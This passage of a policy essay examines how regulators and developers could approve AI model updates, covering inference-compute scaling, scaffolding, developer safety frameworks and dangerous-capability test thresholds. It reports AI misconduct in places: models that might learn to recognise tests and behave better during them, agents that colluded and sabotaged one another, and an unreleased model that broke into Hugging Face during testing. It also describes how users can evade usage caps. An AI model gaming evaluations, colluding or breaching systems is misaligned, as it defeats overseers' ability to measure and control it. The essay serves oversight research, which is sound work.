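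The Oxford Martin proposals include a "drift bound" that triggers a new evaluation when the model moves too far from its evaluated state. They also include logs of what the model learned and an architecture that keeps safety behavior in components that don't learn. Under such a scheme, the regulator or developer would approve the learning process instead of each change. The envelope would specify what data the model may learn from, which parts may change and how far. Under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, the provider is expected to determine such changes in advance, which is hard for a model that learns from whatever people type.

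A model that keeps learning is also harder to test, because it can learn from the tests. It might come to recognize them and behave better during them. Switching off learning in the tested copy would keep the tests out of its training, but the model could still have learned to recognize similar questions elsewhere.

If each customer's copy learns separately, there could be as many models as customers. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of an insurance agent whose use of a tool slowly and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally. The developer's own model would still pass every test. To find the problem, the developer would have to test customers' copies, which might mean examining what those copies had learned from private conversations.

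## Capability gains without retraining

A developer that tests every change to its weights can still miss large changes in what its product can do. A model with fixed weights solves harder problems when it has more time, more attempts, better tools or other agents to work with. The developer can supply all of these, and customers can arrange most of them themselves.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) was an early attempt to measure such gains by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* scores 60% on a test, and 70% once it has a new tool. If a model without the tool would need training compute *C′* to reach 70%, the tool's "compute-equivalent gain" is *C′/C*.

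Most of the surveyed techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. On many benchmarks, asking a model to reason step by step helped more than a ninefold increase would. It required no training, but it made answers about ten times as expensive to produce.

The researchers relied on other people's published results rather than running experiments, and they had little confidence in any single figure. Some of the techniques also involved fine-tuning, which would count as a change under an envelope defined by the model's weights. Evaluators have since run the same models under different conditions, which gives a cleaner measure of gains made without retraining.

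### Longer runs

The simplest change is to let the model work for longer. Evaluators usually cap the total number of tokens a model reads and writes in a run. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised those caps to between 5 million and 30 million tokens for six models. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

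On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the token budget from the usual 1 million to 10 million increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many academic fields, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million increased scores by 11.9 points. The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath test used only 12 problems. Scores on medical questions rose by only 0.3 points.

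SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, also gained only 0.3 points. But evaluators already give models up to about 16 million tokens on it, so the usual score included most of the benefit of a larger budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25%.

Hacking tasks matter more for an envelope. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests run with Irregular, an AI security company. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so each further gain took twice as many tokens as the one before. Still, a run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

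The developer sets the maximum length of a run, and customers often choose an effort level within that limit. A model's ability at a given effort level can change from one model to the next. Claude Fable 5 at lower effort often matched earlier models at their highest effort, according to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*.

Memory software can let a model run for longer. A model can take in only so much text at once, and a long job eventually exceeds that limit. With "compaction", the software replaces the older part of the record with a summary so the model can carry on. AISI used this for its 50-million-token runs, and any customer who writes scaffolding can do the same. Another kind of memory is a searchable store of documents. Davidson and colleagues estimated that adding one was equivalent to using more than 43 times the training compute on one text-prediction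 test, and less on others. It added under 10% to running costs.

### Many attempts

A model that usually fails may still succeed if someone runs it often enough. If each attempt has a 5% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

*1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%*

At $10 an attempt, one success costs $200 on average. Anyone with an account can do this, and the developer may see only 50 ordinary-looking sessions.

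The user also has to recognize when an attempt has succeeded. A hacker can easily see whether a break-in worked, but a novice following instructions for a pathogen may have no way to tell good instructions from bad. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers to each problem, which raised scores by amounts ranging from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it wasn't.

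For those figures, the researchers counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct. When they scored only the first or last answer, results fell on most of the benchmarks, so part of the gain depends on being able to pick out the right answer.

### Tools and internet access

A tool lets the model do something outside the conversation, such as search the web, run code or operate a machine. Developers build some tools into their products. Customers connect others through the programming interface, often using software that strangers have published. Connecting a tool this way can take an afternoon.

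Some of the gain from giving a model tools shows up in test scores. Davidson and colleagues describe Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools for about 0.1% of its original training cost. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. The gain from internet access is harder to measure. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, warns that an agent with web access sometimes finds the test's answers online.

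But a tool can also matter without changing any score. Davidson and colleagues cite a project that connected a model to robotic hardware for synthesizing chemicals. The hardware added nothing to the model's knowledge of chemistry, but it let the model use that knowledge to make chemicals. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, took such changes into account when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged the model a low-risk improvement partly because it involved no "risk-critical changes to affordances", meaning what a model has the means to do.

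### Teams of agents

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude wrote 13 million lines of code in 11 days, according to *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026). Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. According to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026), the solution was Prove2Me, a coordination platform that keeps a shared graph of what remains to be proved, so agents can look up which pieces are ready to work on. Tianyi Peng, who now works at Anthropic, designed the platform with collaborators at Columbia University. So a university group can write the software that gets a failing team of agents to work.

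Two months later, a team of 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2 reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me. They had general tools and a shared database, with one agent leading the other 999. The result isn't directly comparable with September's, because the model was newer and the team started with 47 proved steps from the earlier work.

The second team used 2 billion output tokens, a third of the original 6 billion. At the $40 per million listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), those tokens would cost a customer $80,000, not counting the text the agents read. Each agent also needed its own virtual machine, because a single shared machine ran out of capacity at about 100 agents. A company or a government could afford this, but most individuals could not.

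Adding agents doesn't always help. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of Claude agents failed to coordinate, colluded, and sabotaged one another. The agents did worst when they interacted as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. A developer that tests one agent at a time would miss both the extra ability and the extra misbehavior.

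### Better agent software

Scaffolding also determines when a model plans, when it checks its work and how it responds to errors. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. One scaffold was a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The other two had the model plan first, and one of these also had it rate its own progress.

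For Claude Opus 4.7, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points on the harder tasks if runs spoiled by a software bug are excluded, and by 14 points if they are counted as failures. The plain loop also had somewhat different tools, so planning may not explain the whole difference. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results went against this.

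Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed results for 18 models on a public leaderboard of agent benchmarks. In the strongest cases, a model with a specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. The same scaffold helped some models and hurt others, so a developer working under an envelope can't assume that a scaffold tested with the old weights will have the same effect on the new ones.

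METR (2026) found more reassuring results when it tested whether Claude Code and Codex, the coding products Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models, beat METR's general-purpose scaffolds. It measured the length of task, in human working time, that each combination of model and scaffold could complete. Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of statistical resamples of the results, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat METR's scaffold for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result.

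These findings are consistent with each other if most of the gain comes from replacing a poor scaffold with a competent one. Competent scaffolds may differ much less from one another. A developer that tests with a weak scaffold could then badly underestimate its model's capabilities, while one that tests with a good scaffold may already see most of what a rival scaffold could add that month.

### A limit that depends on the budget

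Suppose an envelope limits a model's hacking ability, measured by AISI's "80% time horizon". This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. An updated model stays inside the envelope if its horizon is under eight hours.

For models at the frontier, AISI puts the horizon at roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If it rises smoothly between those points (a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales), the horizon in hours at a budget of *B* million tokens is

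*H = 2 × (B / 2.5)^0.65*

The model passes easily at 2.5 million tokens, but at 25 million its horizon is about 9 hours, so it fails. It crosses the limit at about 21 million tokens. The formula gives 40 hours at 250 million tokens, but AISI's two figures stop at 50 million and the curve may flatten beyond that.

Suppose the developer raises the token cap in its coding product from 2.5 million to 25 million. The weights are the same, so a release process that requires tests only when the weights change won't trigger any. If the developer reruns the old test at the old budget, it will get the same result, which doesn't show what the model can do with the larger budget.

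*The Last Ones* is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. No model completed it with less than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens. Under a rule that an updated model must not complete the attack, Mythos Preview would therefore pass if tested with 10 million tokens and fail with 100 million. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

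A small token budget can also hide the difference between an update and its baseline. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its figures for one recent model rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the gap between that model and the frontier grew from an hour and 20 minutes to 10 hours.

### Writing inference into the envelope

Laws that identify frontier models by training compute have a similar gap. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. With 10,000 times more inference compute, it might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) notes that the EU AI Act's rules cover general-purpose "models", while the systems built around them may be becoming the larger source of risk. Ord notes that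 the EU's code of practice does require developers to take inference compute into account.

An envelope could deal with this by requiring tests at the largest budget that anyone is likely to use. These tests can be fairly cheap. AISI's suite has 71 narrow hacking tasks, so five attempts at each would cost about $3,550 at its average of $10 per attempt. One set of long runs also estimates the model's performance at smaller budgets, because the tester can record how many tokens the model had used when it solved each task. The estimate is imperfect if the agent knows its budget, since it may rush to submit something when it is running out of tokens.

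The difficulty is deciding what "largest" means. AISI wants to define a minimum informative budget, the point at which extra compute no longer brings harder tasks within reach. McFadyen and colleagues use a related check. They take the gain from the last doubling of the budget and convert it to points per tenfold increase:

*g = [score at the cap − score at half the cap] / log₁₀ 2*

They treat a curve as nearly flat when *g* is below 1. A model that scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 62% at 50 million has a *g* of 6.6, so the tester should keep going. On the hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token cap. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* argues that returns diminish and that training compute still bounds a model's total capability. That is a good reason to expect a ceiling, but it doesn't show how much a tester would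 have to spend to reach it. On one Epoch AI benchmark, a recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models couldn't. At Fable 5.2's list price of $8 per million input tokens, a billion tokens would cost at least $8,000.

The developer could instead limit inference and tool access in the envelope. For example, the approval might cover 25 million tokens per task, teams of up to 20 agents and a fixed list of tools, and expanding any of these would be a trigger. Limits could also differ between customers. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards on biology and hacking, while approved organizations can apply for Mythos. An envelope would have to list them as two products, even though a record of the weights would show only one model.

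Limits work only where the developer can enforce them. A customer can get around a cap on each task by saving a summary and starting a new session. A cap on each account's spending is harder to avoid, though someone determined could open several accounts. Developers can't enforce any of these limits on a model once they have published its weights.

Scheduled retesting covers some of what is left. Epoch AI points out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, an $8,000 run costs $80 two years later, so a budget that seemed unrealistic at approval becomes affordable for a teenager. An approval that expires after, say, six months would force the developer to retest the same weights at current prices and with current scaffolds. If the model fails, a developer that runs it on its own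 servers can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model.

### Scaffolding that outsiders build later

One objection is that outsiders keep improving scaffolds after the developer has finished testing, so the capability score approved in an envelope would be out of date as soon as someone publishes a better agent.

Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer" for this, setting the limit below the dangerous level. If a score of 60% on some test would be dangerous and better scaffolding might add 28 points, as in Starace's largest gap, the developer would have to stop at 32%. A buffer that wide would send many harmless updates to a full assessment. A developer that already tests with a strong scaffold could justify a narrower one, and METR's results give some support for that.

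How much narrower the envelope should be is a guess. Starace cites earlier work in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little effort put into the agent and 62.2% with a lot. That gap is between weak and strong methods, but setting a buffer requires estimating how much the strongest methods will improve over the life of an approval. Gundlach and colleagues say their data can't show how scaffolds have improved over time. A developer could measure this by keeping an old model and testing it every few months with the best public scaffold at the time.

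The developer of a hosted model also has the advantage that outsiders' agents have to run through its service. The developer can watch for accounts that suddenly spend heavily on a few hacking problems, which Ord considers the most likely early threat, and can change the limits the same day. With published weights, the buffer has to be right on the day of release because the developer can't take the model back.

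## Setting the point at which a full assessment is due

A capability limit only helps if someone checks each updated model against it, but running every dangerous capability test on every release would be slow and expensive. Developers therefore have to decide which updates need a full assessment, and several explain how in their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a framework.

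These frameworks already work much like change envelopes that the companies issue to themselves. The baseline is usually the last model that had a full assessment, and the trigger is some gain in capability over it. An update that falls short of the trigger can go out without another full assessment.

### How Anthropic's trigger changed

Anthropic is the easiest company to follow because it publishes the old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy and a log of changes. The first version, from 2023, required a full round of tests at least every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late, according to the log (Anthropic, 2026). It found that the short interval led teams to test often instead of testing well, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months.

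Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains the later form of this rule, which required a comprehensive assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last model assessed this way. A model met that description if its gains on automated tests in risky domains were equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. If a model met neither condition, "no further testing is necessary".

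Effective compute resembles Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain, and it credits better algorithms as well as more computing. Suppose, to simplify, that each doubling of training compute adds *d* points to a test score. A model that scores *Δ* points above the last assessed one then has an effective compute multiple of

*K = 2^(Δ/d)*

If *d* is 3, a 5-point gain makes *K* about 3.2, and the model needs no assessment. If *d* is 2, the same gain makes *K* about 5.7, and the model needs one. Whether an assessment is due can therefore depend on the company's own estimate of the scaling trend. Anthropic called the measurement "an open research question" and warned that it might replace the metric.

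Measuring from the last assessed model was sound because it captures the combined effect of successive updates, which is also why the FDA compares updates with the original device. Four updates that each bring a 1.5-fold increase add up to about a 5.1-fold increase, so the fourth triggers an assessment.

The fourfold threshold mattered less for updates than it seems to, though. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during the main training run, but it had no metric for the combined effect of fine-tuning, better prompting and scaffolding, so it counted months instead. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, so a single one of them could in principle exceed the threshold. Yet six months of changes counted the same whether the changes were trivial or large. The automated tests might detect a big jump sooner,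 and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could order an assessment at any time.

Anthropic also dropped a numerical buffer meant to cover the time between assessments. Its original policy called for tests that could show a model would stay below a dangerous level even after a sixfold increase in effective compute. Because a new assessment was due at fourfold, this would have left a spare factor of 1.5. In 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one subject to establish the buffer, and it switched to informal forecasts.

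Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. Between reports, it must produce an extra analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. A similar rule, with a 30-day deadline, applies to models it uses only internally. The policy still sets a regular schedule, but it no longer uses a numerical multiple and doesn't quantify "significantly".

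A model that falls short of "significantly more capable" could go about seven months without being covered by a Risk Report. A report's coverage date can be 30 days before publication, so a model released the day after that date would first be covered in the next report, up to six months later. Anthropic normally publishes a system card, a technical report on a single model, at release, so some public analysis would usually be available before then.

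An envelope depends on someone fixing tests in advance, which Anthropic tried and found impractical. According to the log, its board approved the evaluations beforehand until 2024, when the company stopped this because its most accurate tests changed too often. It now argues case by case that a model is far enough from danger.

### The rules at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) comes closest to a working envelope for updates. The company carries out a full assessment, which it calls a "critical capability assessment", before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. After that, it typically runs a smaller check after each round of post-training. This check covers where the model came from, its size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks, and may include light versions of the dangerous capability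 tests.

Google DeepMind repeats the full assessment only if a new version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and the company believes that the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a material gain in performance was enough on its own.

The added condition is useful because a version that is much better at translation probably doesn't need a new round of weapons tests. But outsiders could check whether a score went up, while the effect on the company's earlier argument is a matter of opinion, judged by the people who made that argument.

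Google DeepMind treats versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same main training run, so post-training updates, however many, do not produce a "new" model that automatically gets a full assessment. The smaller check normally follows a post-training run, so a longer token budget or a better scaffold would not by itself prompt one. When the company does a full assessment, it tries to use the scaffolding and inference compute that the finished product is likely to have.

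OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) bases its thresholds on how dangerous a model is rather than on a comparison with the previous model. In areas such as biology and cybersecurity, a model is "High" if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. The framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching either threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks.

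The covered examples include "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability" (a distilled model is a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one). This criterion is circular, since a developer usually learns of an unexpected gain by testing for it. A footnote exempts most of these cases. If OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or compresses a model that was below High, the result "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless the company has reason to suspect a significant gain.

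That footnote matters less as the models improve, because it covers only descendants of models below High. OpenAI placed its Astra model at Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026 (*Path to Astra*). But an update to a model already at High can also avoid a new assessment if the old Safeguards Report still covers it. The trigger for incremental updates is a gain in capability, so it would miss a fine-tune that only weakened such a model's refusals.

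OpenAI's rule handles changes outside the weights better than Google DeepMind's because it covers significant new features and opening a model to fine-tuning by customers, when these mean the old reports no longer apply. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, settles unclear cases. OpenAI expects to change all this, and wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needs an approach that goes beyond the current framework.

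### Updates that developers cleared themselves

In August 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, less than three months after Opus 4. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* applied the "notably more capable" rule and found that the new model met neither criterion, but Anthropic tested it anyway and published the results. *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, a review of the release, notes that the whole process was optional. It also quotes Windsurf, a coding platform, which found that Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4 by one standard deviation on its test of junior developer work. Customers can evidently notice a gain too small to trigger an assessment, which is fine if the gain has no bearing on the dangerous subjects.

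OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said it wouldn't get one because it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). The label was defensible, since OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models such as o1. But GPT-4.1 was also a clear improvement on GPT-4o. OpenAI reported in its announcement that paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time.

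Because the card was missing, outsiders had to take the label on trust, though OpenAI may still have run the tests. A capability comparison would also not show that GPT-4.1 became more misaligned than GPT-4o in Dubiński and colleagues' insecure-code experiments.

Whether an update needs a full assessment can depend on which model it is compared with, as Anthropic's releases in 2026 show. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. That was true of capability, but Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, while anyone could use Opus 4.8. Suppose a restricted model scores 90 on a hacking test and the public one scores 60. An update that raises the public model's score to 85 would leave it below the company's best model, but the public would have a model that scores 25 points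 higher than before.

Besides making the comparison, Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misalignment and hacking. Without safeguards, the model was somewhat better than its predecessor on most of the hacking tests. Anthropic judged the remaining risk low given its safeguards. For Claude Opus 5 in July, it used the more relevant comparison. Its *System Card* (2026) describes the model as not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the strongest model open to the general public. The new model could still be more capable in one dangerous subject, so the separate tests still matter.

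The most serious dispute is over what OpenAI did after a model reached a threshold. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had broken its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to count as High in cybersecurity. For such models, the framework calls for safeguards against misuse by customers and, before large-scale use inside the company, safeguards against the model's own misalignment. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place. If so, OpenAI may also have broken a California law that holds developers to their published frameworks.

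OpenAI replied that the misalignment safeguards were meant only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

Both readings have some basis in OpenAI's published table. The column of required safeguards lists the misalignment safeguards with no condition attached. The column beside it, which describes the risk, contains the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI wrote the rule, decided what it meant and then judged that its model fell outside it. An FDA-style reviewer could have asked about the ambiguity before the release depended on it.

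### Numbers and judgment

A numeric trigger is appealing because an outsider with the test scores can work out whether the developer should have done a full assessment. Nobody can do that with a trigger like "significantly more capable". Two honest employees could disagree about whether a model meets it, and one who wants to release the model soon has a reason to say it doesn't.

Numerical thresholds require a stable quantity to measure, however, and Anthropic has had trouble finding one. Its threshold for automated AI research partly depends on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold at double the rate. The company clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July to specify that the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools merely cancel out a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic conceded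 that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A score can also cross a numerical threshold by chance. Suppose a full assessment is due whenever the score on a hacking suite rises by more than 5 percentage points, and the suite has 71 tasks, like AISI's. If the same model is tested twice, with an even chance of passing each task and one attempt per task, its second score will be more than 5 points higher about 28% of the time. Making five attempts at each task in both tests lowers that to about 9%. The developer could raise the threshold instead, but would then miss more real gains.

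Judgment is more flexible, and sometimes it is the only option. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its research-automation threshold had become increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore decided to write a risk report for every frontier model clearly better than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This was sensible because uncertainty led to more analysis.

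The best arrangement is probably to set numeric triggers that always require a full assessment and to allow judgment only to add more. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer could order an assessment that the numbers did not require but had no power to waive one that they did. For updates, an assessment could be due after a fixed interval or a fixed gain on any dangerous capability test, both measured from the last fully assessed version. Scoring each subject separately would keep a flat result in biology from hiding a jump in hacking.

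### Leaving the decision to the developer

There are good reasons to let the company run the tests and apply the rule, and the most practical is speed. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and that it had built automated tests to keep up. An outside office that had to approve every update would soon have a backlog.

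Developers also have information that outsiders lack. Google DeepMind uses information about how much its models speed up its own work to judge whether they can automate AI research. An outside reviewer would have to ask for this information, and there are few such reviewers. Anthropic points out that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for outside review of reports like its own.

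A rule that a company sets for itself can also constrain it when following the rule delays major work. OpenAI says that, after early evidence that Astra might be Critical, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and put its largest planned training run on hold. This evidence is mixed because the company was also reacting to an incident in which one of its unreleased models, during testing, broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

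That incident counts against the argument from knowledge. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) cites chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A developer's private knowledge is most useful when its estimates are accurate, but an update that needs a full assessment is often one whose abilities the developer has misjudged.

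The conflict of interest is plainer, because the leadership of both Anthropic and OpenAI makes the final decision about release, and each company earns money from releasing. It is also unclear whether OpenAI still has its preparedness team, whose job is to assess catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

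In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework". The company sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. It must get outside review of a Risk Report only if a model passes the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can now also request an outside review.

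Williams and Freund also point out that under the old policy, admitting that a model had reached a higher threshold would have meant expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to admit it. The same applies to the trigger for a full assessment. Staff will look much harder for reasons why an update doesn't qualify if the assessment delays a release by two months than if it takes a week of mostly automated testing.

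The developer can also change the rule. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the February rewrite, noted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Some changes made it stricter, such as one in April that gave the Trust the power to approve outside reviewers.

Others are harder to defend. In May Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so that a model now meets it only if it can stand in for scarce world-class experts. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a critical review of that model's system card, says the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and objects that the system card presented the change as a clarification. Anthropic had called it a revision in the policy itself. Anthropic argues that the new wording better matches the threat it worries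 about, but a medical device manufacturer with an equally good argument would generally have to submit it to the FDA before relying on the new wording.

Anthropic does record its changes, and its board has to approve them. A developer could go further without losing much speed by freezing its trigger for a year at a time and applying any loosening only to models trained after the change. It could also let outsiders check its decisions that an update doesn't need a full assessment. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether it reached the right conclusions. If the reviewer also retested a random sample of the updates that the company had judged "not significantly more capable", it could find out how often that judgment was wrong without delaying any release.

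## Dangerous capability tests as acceptance criteria

When an update needs a check, the check has to end in a pass or a fail. For catastrophic risks, developers rely on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help with weapons, hacking or automated AI research. To use one as an acceptance criterion, the developer has to decide in advance which score is too high.

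### The danger line and the alert line

Suppose a developer has a suite of 100 hacking tasks and concludes that a model able to solve half of them would be dangerous without stronger safeguards. That makes 50% the *danger line*. But an update that scores 49% shouldn't be released either, because a score on 100 tasks depends partly on luck. So the developer also sets a lower *alert line*, say 40%, similar to Davidson and colleagues' safety buffer, and writes both numbers into the envelope.

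Each update then goes through a short automated battery that includes the 100 tasks. If the model scores below 40%, the update can go out. If it scores 40% or more, the developer holds the update and runs the long version, with bigger token budgets, better scaffolding, human experts and perhaps an outside tester. Crossing the alert line means that the short battery can no longer rule out danger, not that the model is dangerous.

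Developers already have some of these parts. Google DeepMind's smaller check after each round of post-training is close to a short battery. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model as the public Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards) gives "benchmarks of notable capability" for its biology tests. A score above 0.80 on a long virology task counts as notable, as does beating three-quarters of the 57 people who took an RNA design test.

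OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests that bear on each risk level separately from "additional informational assessments". An envelope needs the same separation, because otherwise the developer could wait for the results before deciding which tests counted.

Nobody knows exactly where to set the threshold for a dangerous capability. For example, a developer can measure how well experts do on a virology test, but no experiment has shown which score would make a model useful to a terrorist.

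### How much room to leave

Let *p* be the share of such tasks that a model can really solve. On a test of *n* tasks, its score will typically miss *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the developer accepts a 5% chance of passing a model that is exactly on the danger line *D*, the alert line *A* should be about

*A = D − 1.645 × √(D(1 − D)/n)*

With a danger line of 50% and 100 tasks, that gives 42%, so an alert line of 40% is slightly cautious. A model on the danger line would score below 40%, and so pass, about 1.8% of the time. If 50% were the only limit, the same model would pass 46% of the time. With only 25 tasks and an alert line of 40%, it would pass 11% of the time.

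The drawback is false alarms. A model whose true success rate is 35% will reach 40% about 17% of the time, so a developer that updates monthly would run the long version unnecessarily about twice a year. With 400 tasks, the false alarm rate falls to about 2%, and a model on the danger line almost never passes. Running the same 100 tasks four times takes less work than writing 300 new ones, but it only reduces the effect of chance in individual attempts and doesn't test skills that the tasks don't cover.

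This arithmetic assumes that the testers got the model's best performance. If an attacker could get the model to solve 50% of the tasks but the testers got only 40%, the model would pass 46% of the time despite the margin. The alert line would have to drop to 30% to bring that chance back below 2%.

The developer also has to say beforehand which version it will test. If it tests ten versions that are all at the danger threshold, the chance that at least one passes and can be released is about 16%.

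Changes to a test can look like changes in the model. Anthropic recently updated the software for its virology questions. Opus 5 scored 0.59 under the old software and 0.55 under the new, while Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, so their ranking reversed. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, which seems fair. But a developer that tested its baseline on one version and its update on the other could report a gain or loss that never happened, so it should rerun the baseline whenever it changes the test.

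### What the tests involve and what they cost

Biology tests cover two threats. The first is that a model helps someone with basic training make a known weapon. Tests include troubleshooting questions with images, long tasks on obtaining a pathogen, and designing DNA that evades screening by synthesis companies. The second is that a model replaces the rare expert needed to design something new. Anthropic tests for this by giving the model a few measurements of unfamiliar RNA sequences and asking for better ones, or by asking which altered viral shells will assemble. Experts also spend time with the model and rate how much it helped them.

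Hacking tests are the easiest to automate, because a computer can check whether a break-in worked. ExploitBench gives the model a vulnerable build of the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and software checks how far the attack got.

Tests for automated AI research are the least settled. In Anthropic's CoBench, a model gets the company's code, logs and messages as they stood at a past moment and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. METR has models compete to train a small language model under tight limits, and sets an open-ended research task that ends in a written report.

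The costs below come from Anthropic's testing of Mythos 5.1 and METR's review of the same model.

| Test | Area | One round | Practical for every update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA design | Biology | 8 attempts of up to 2 hours, plus outside grading | Yes |
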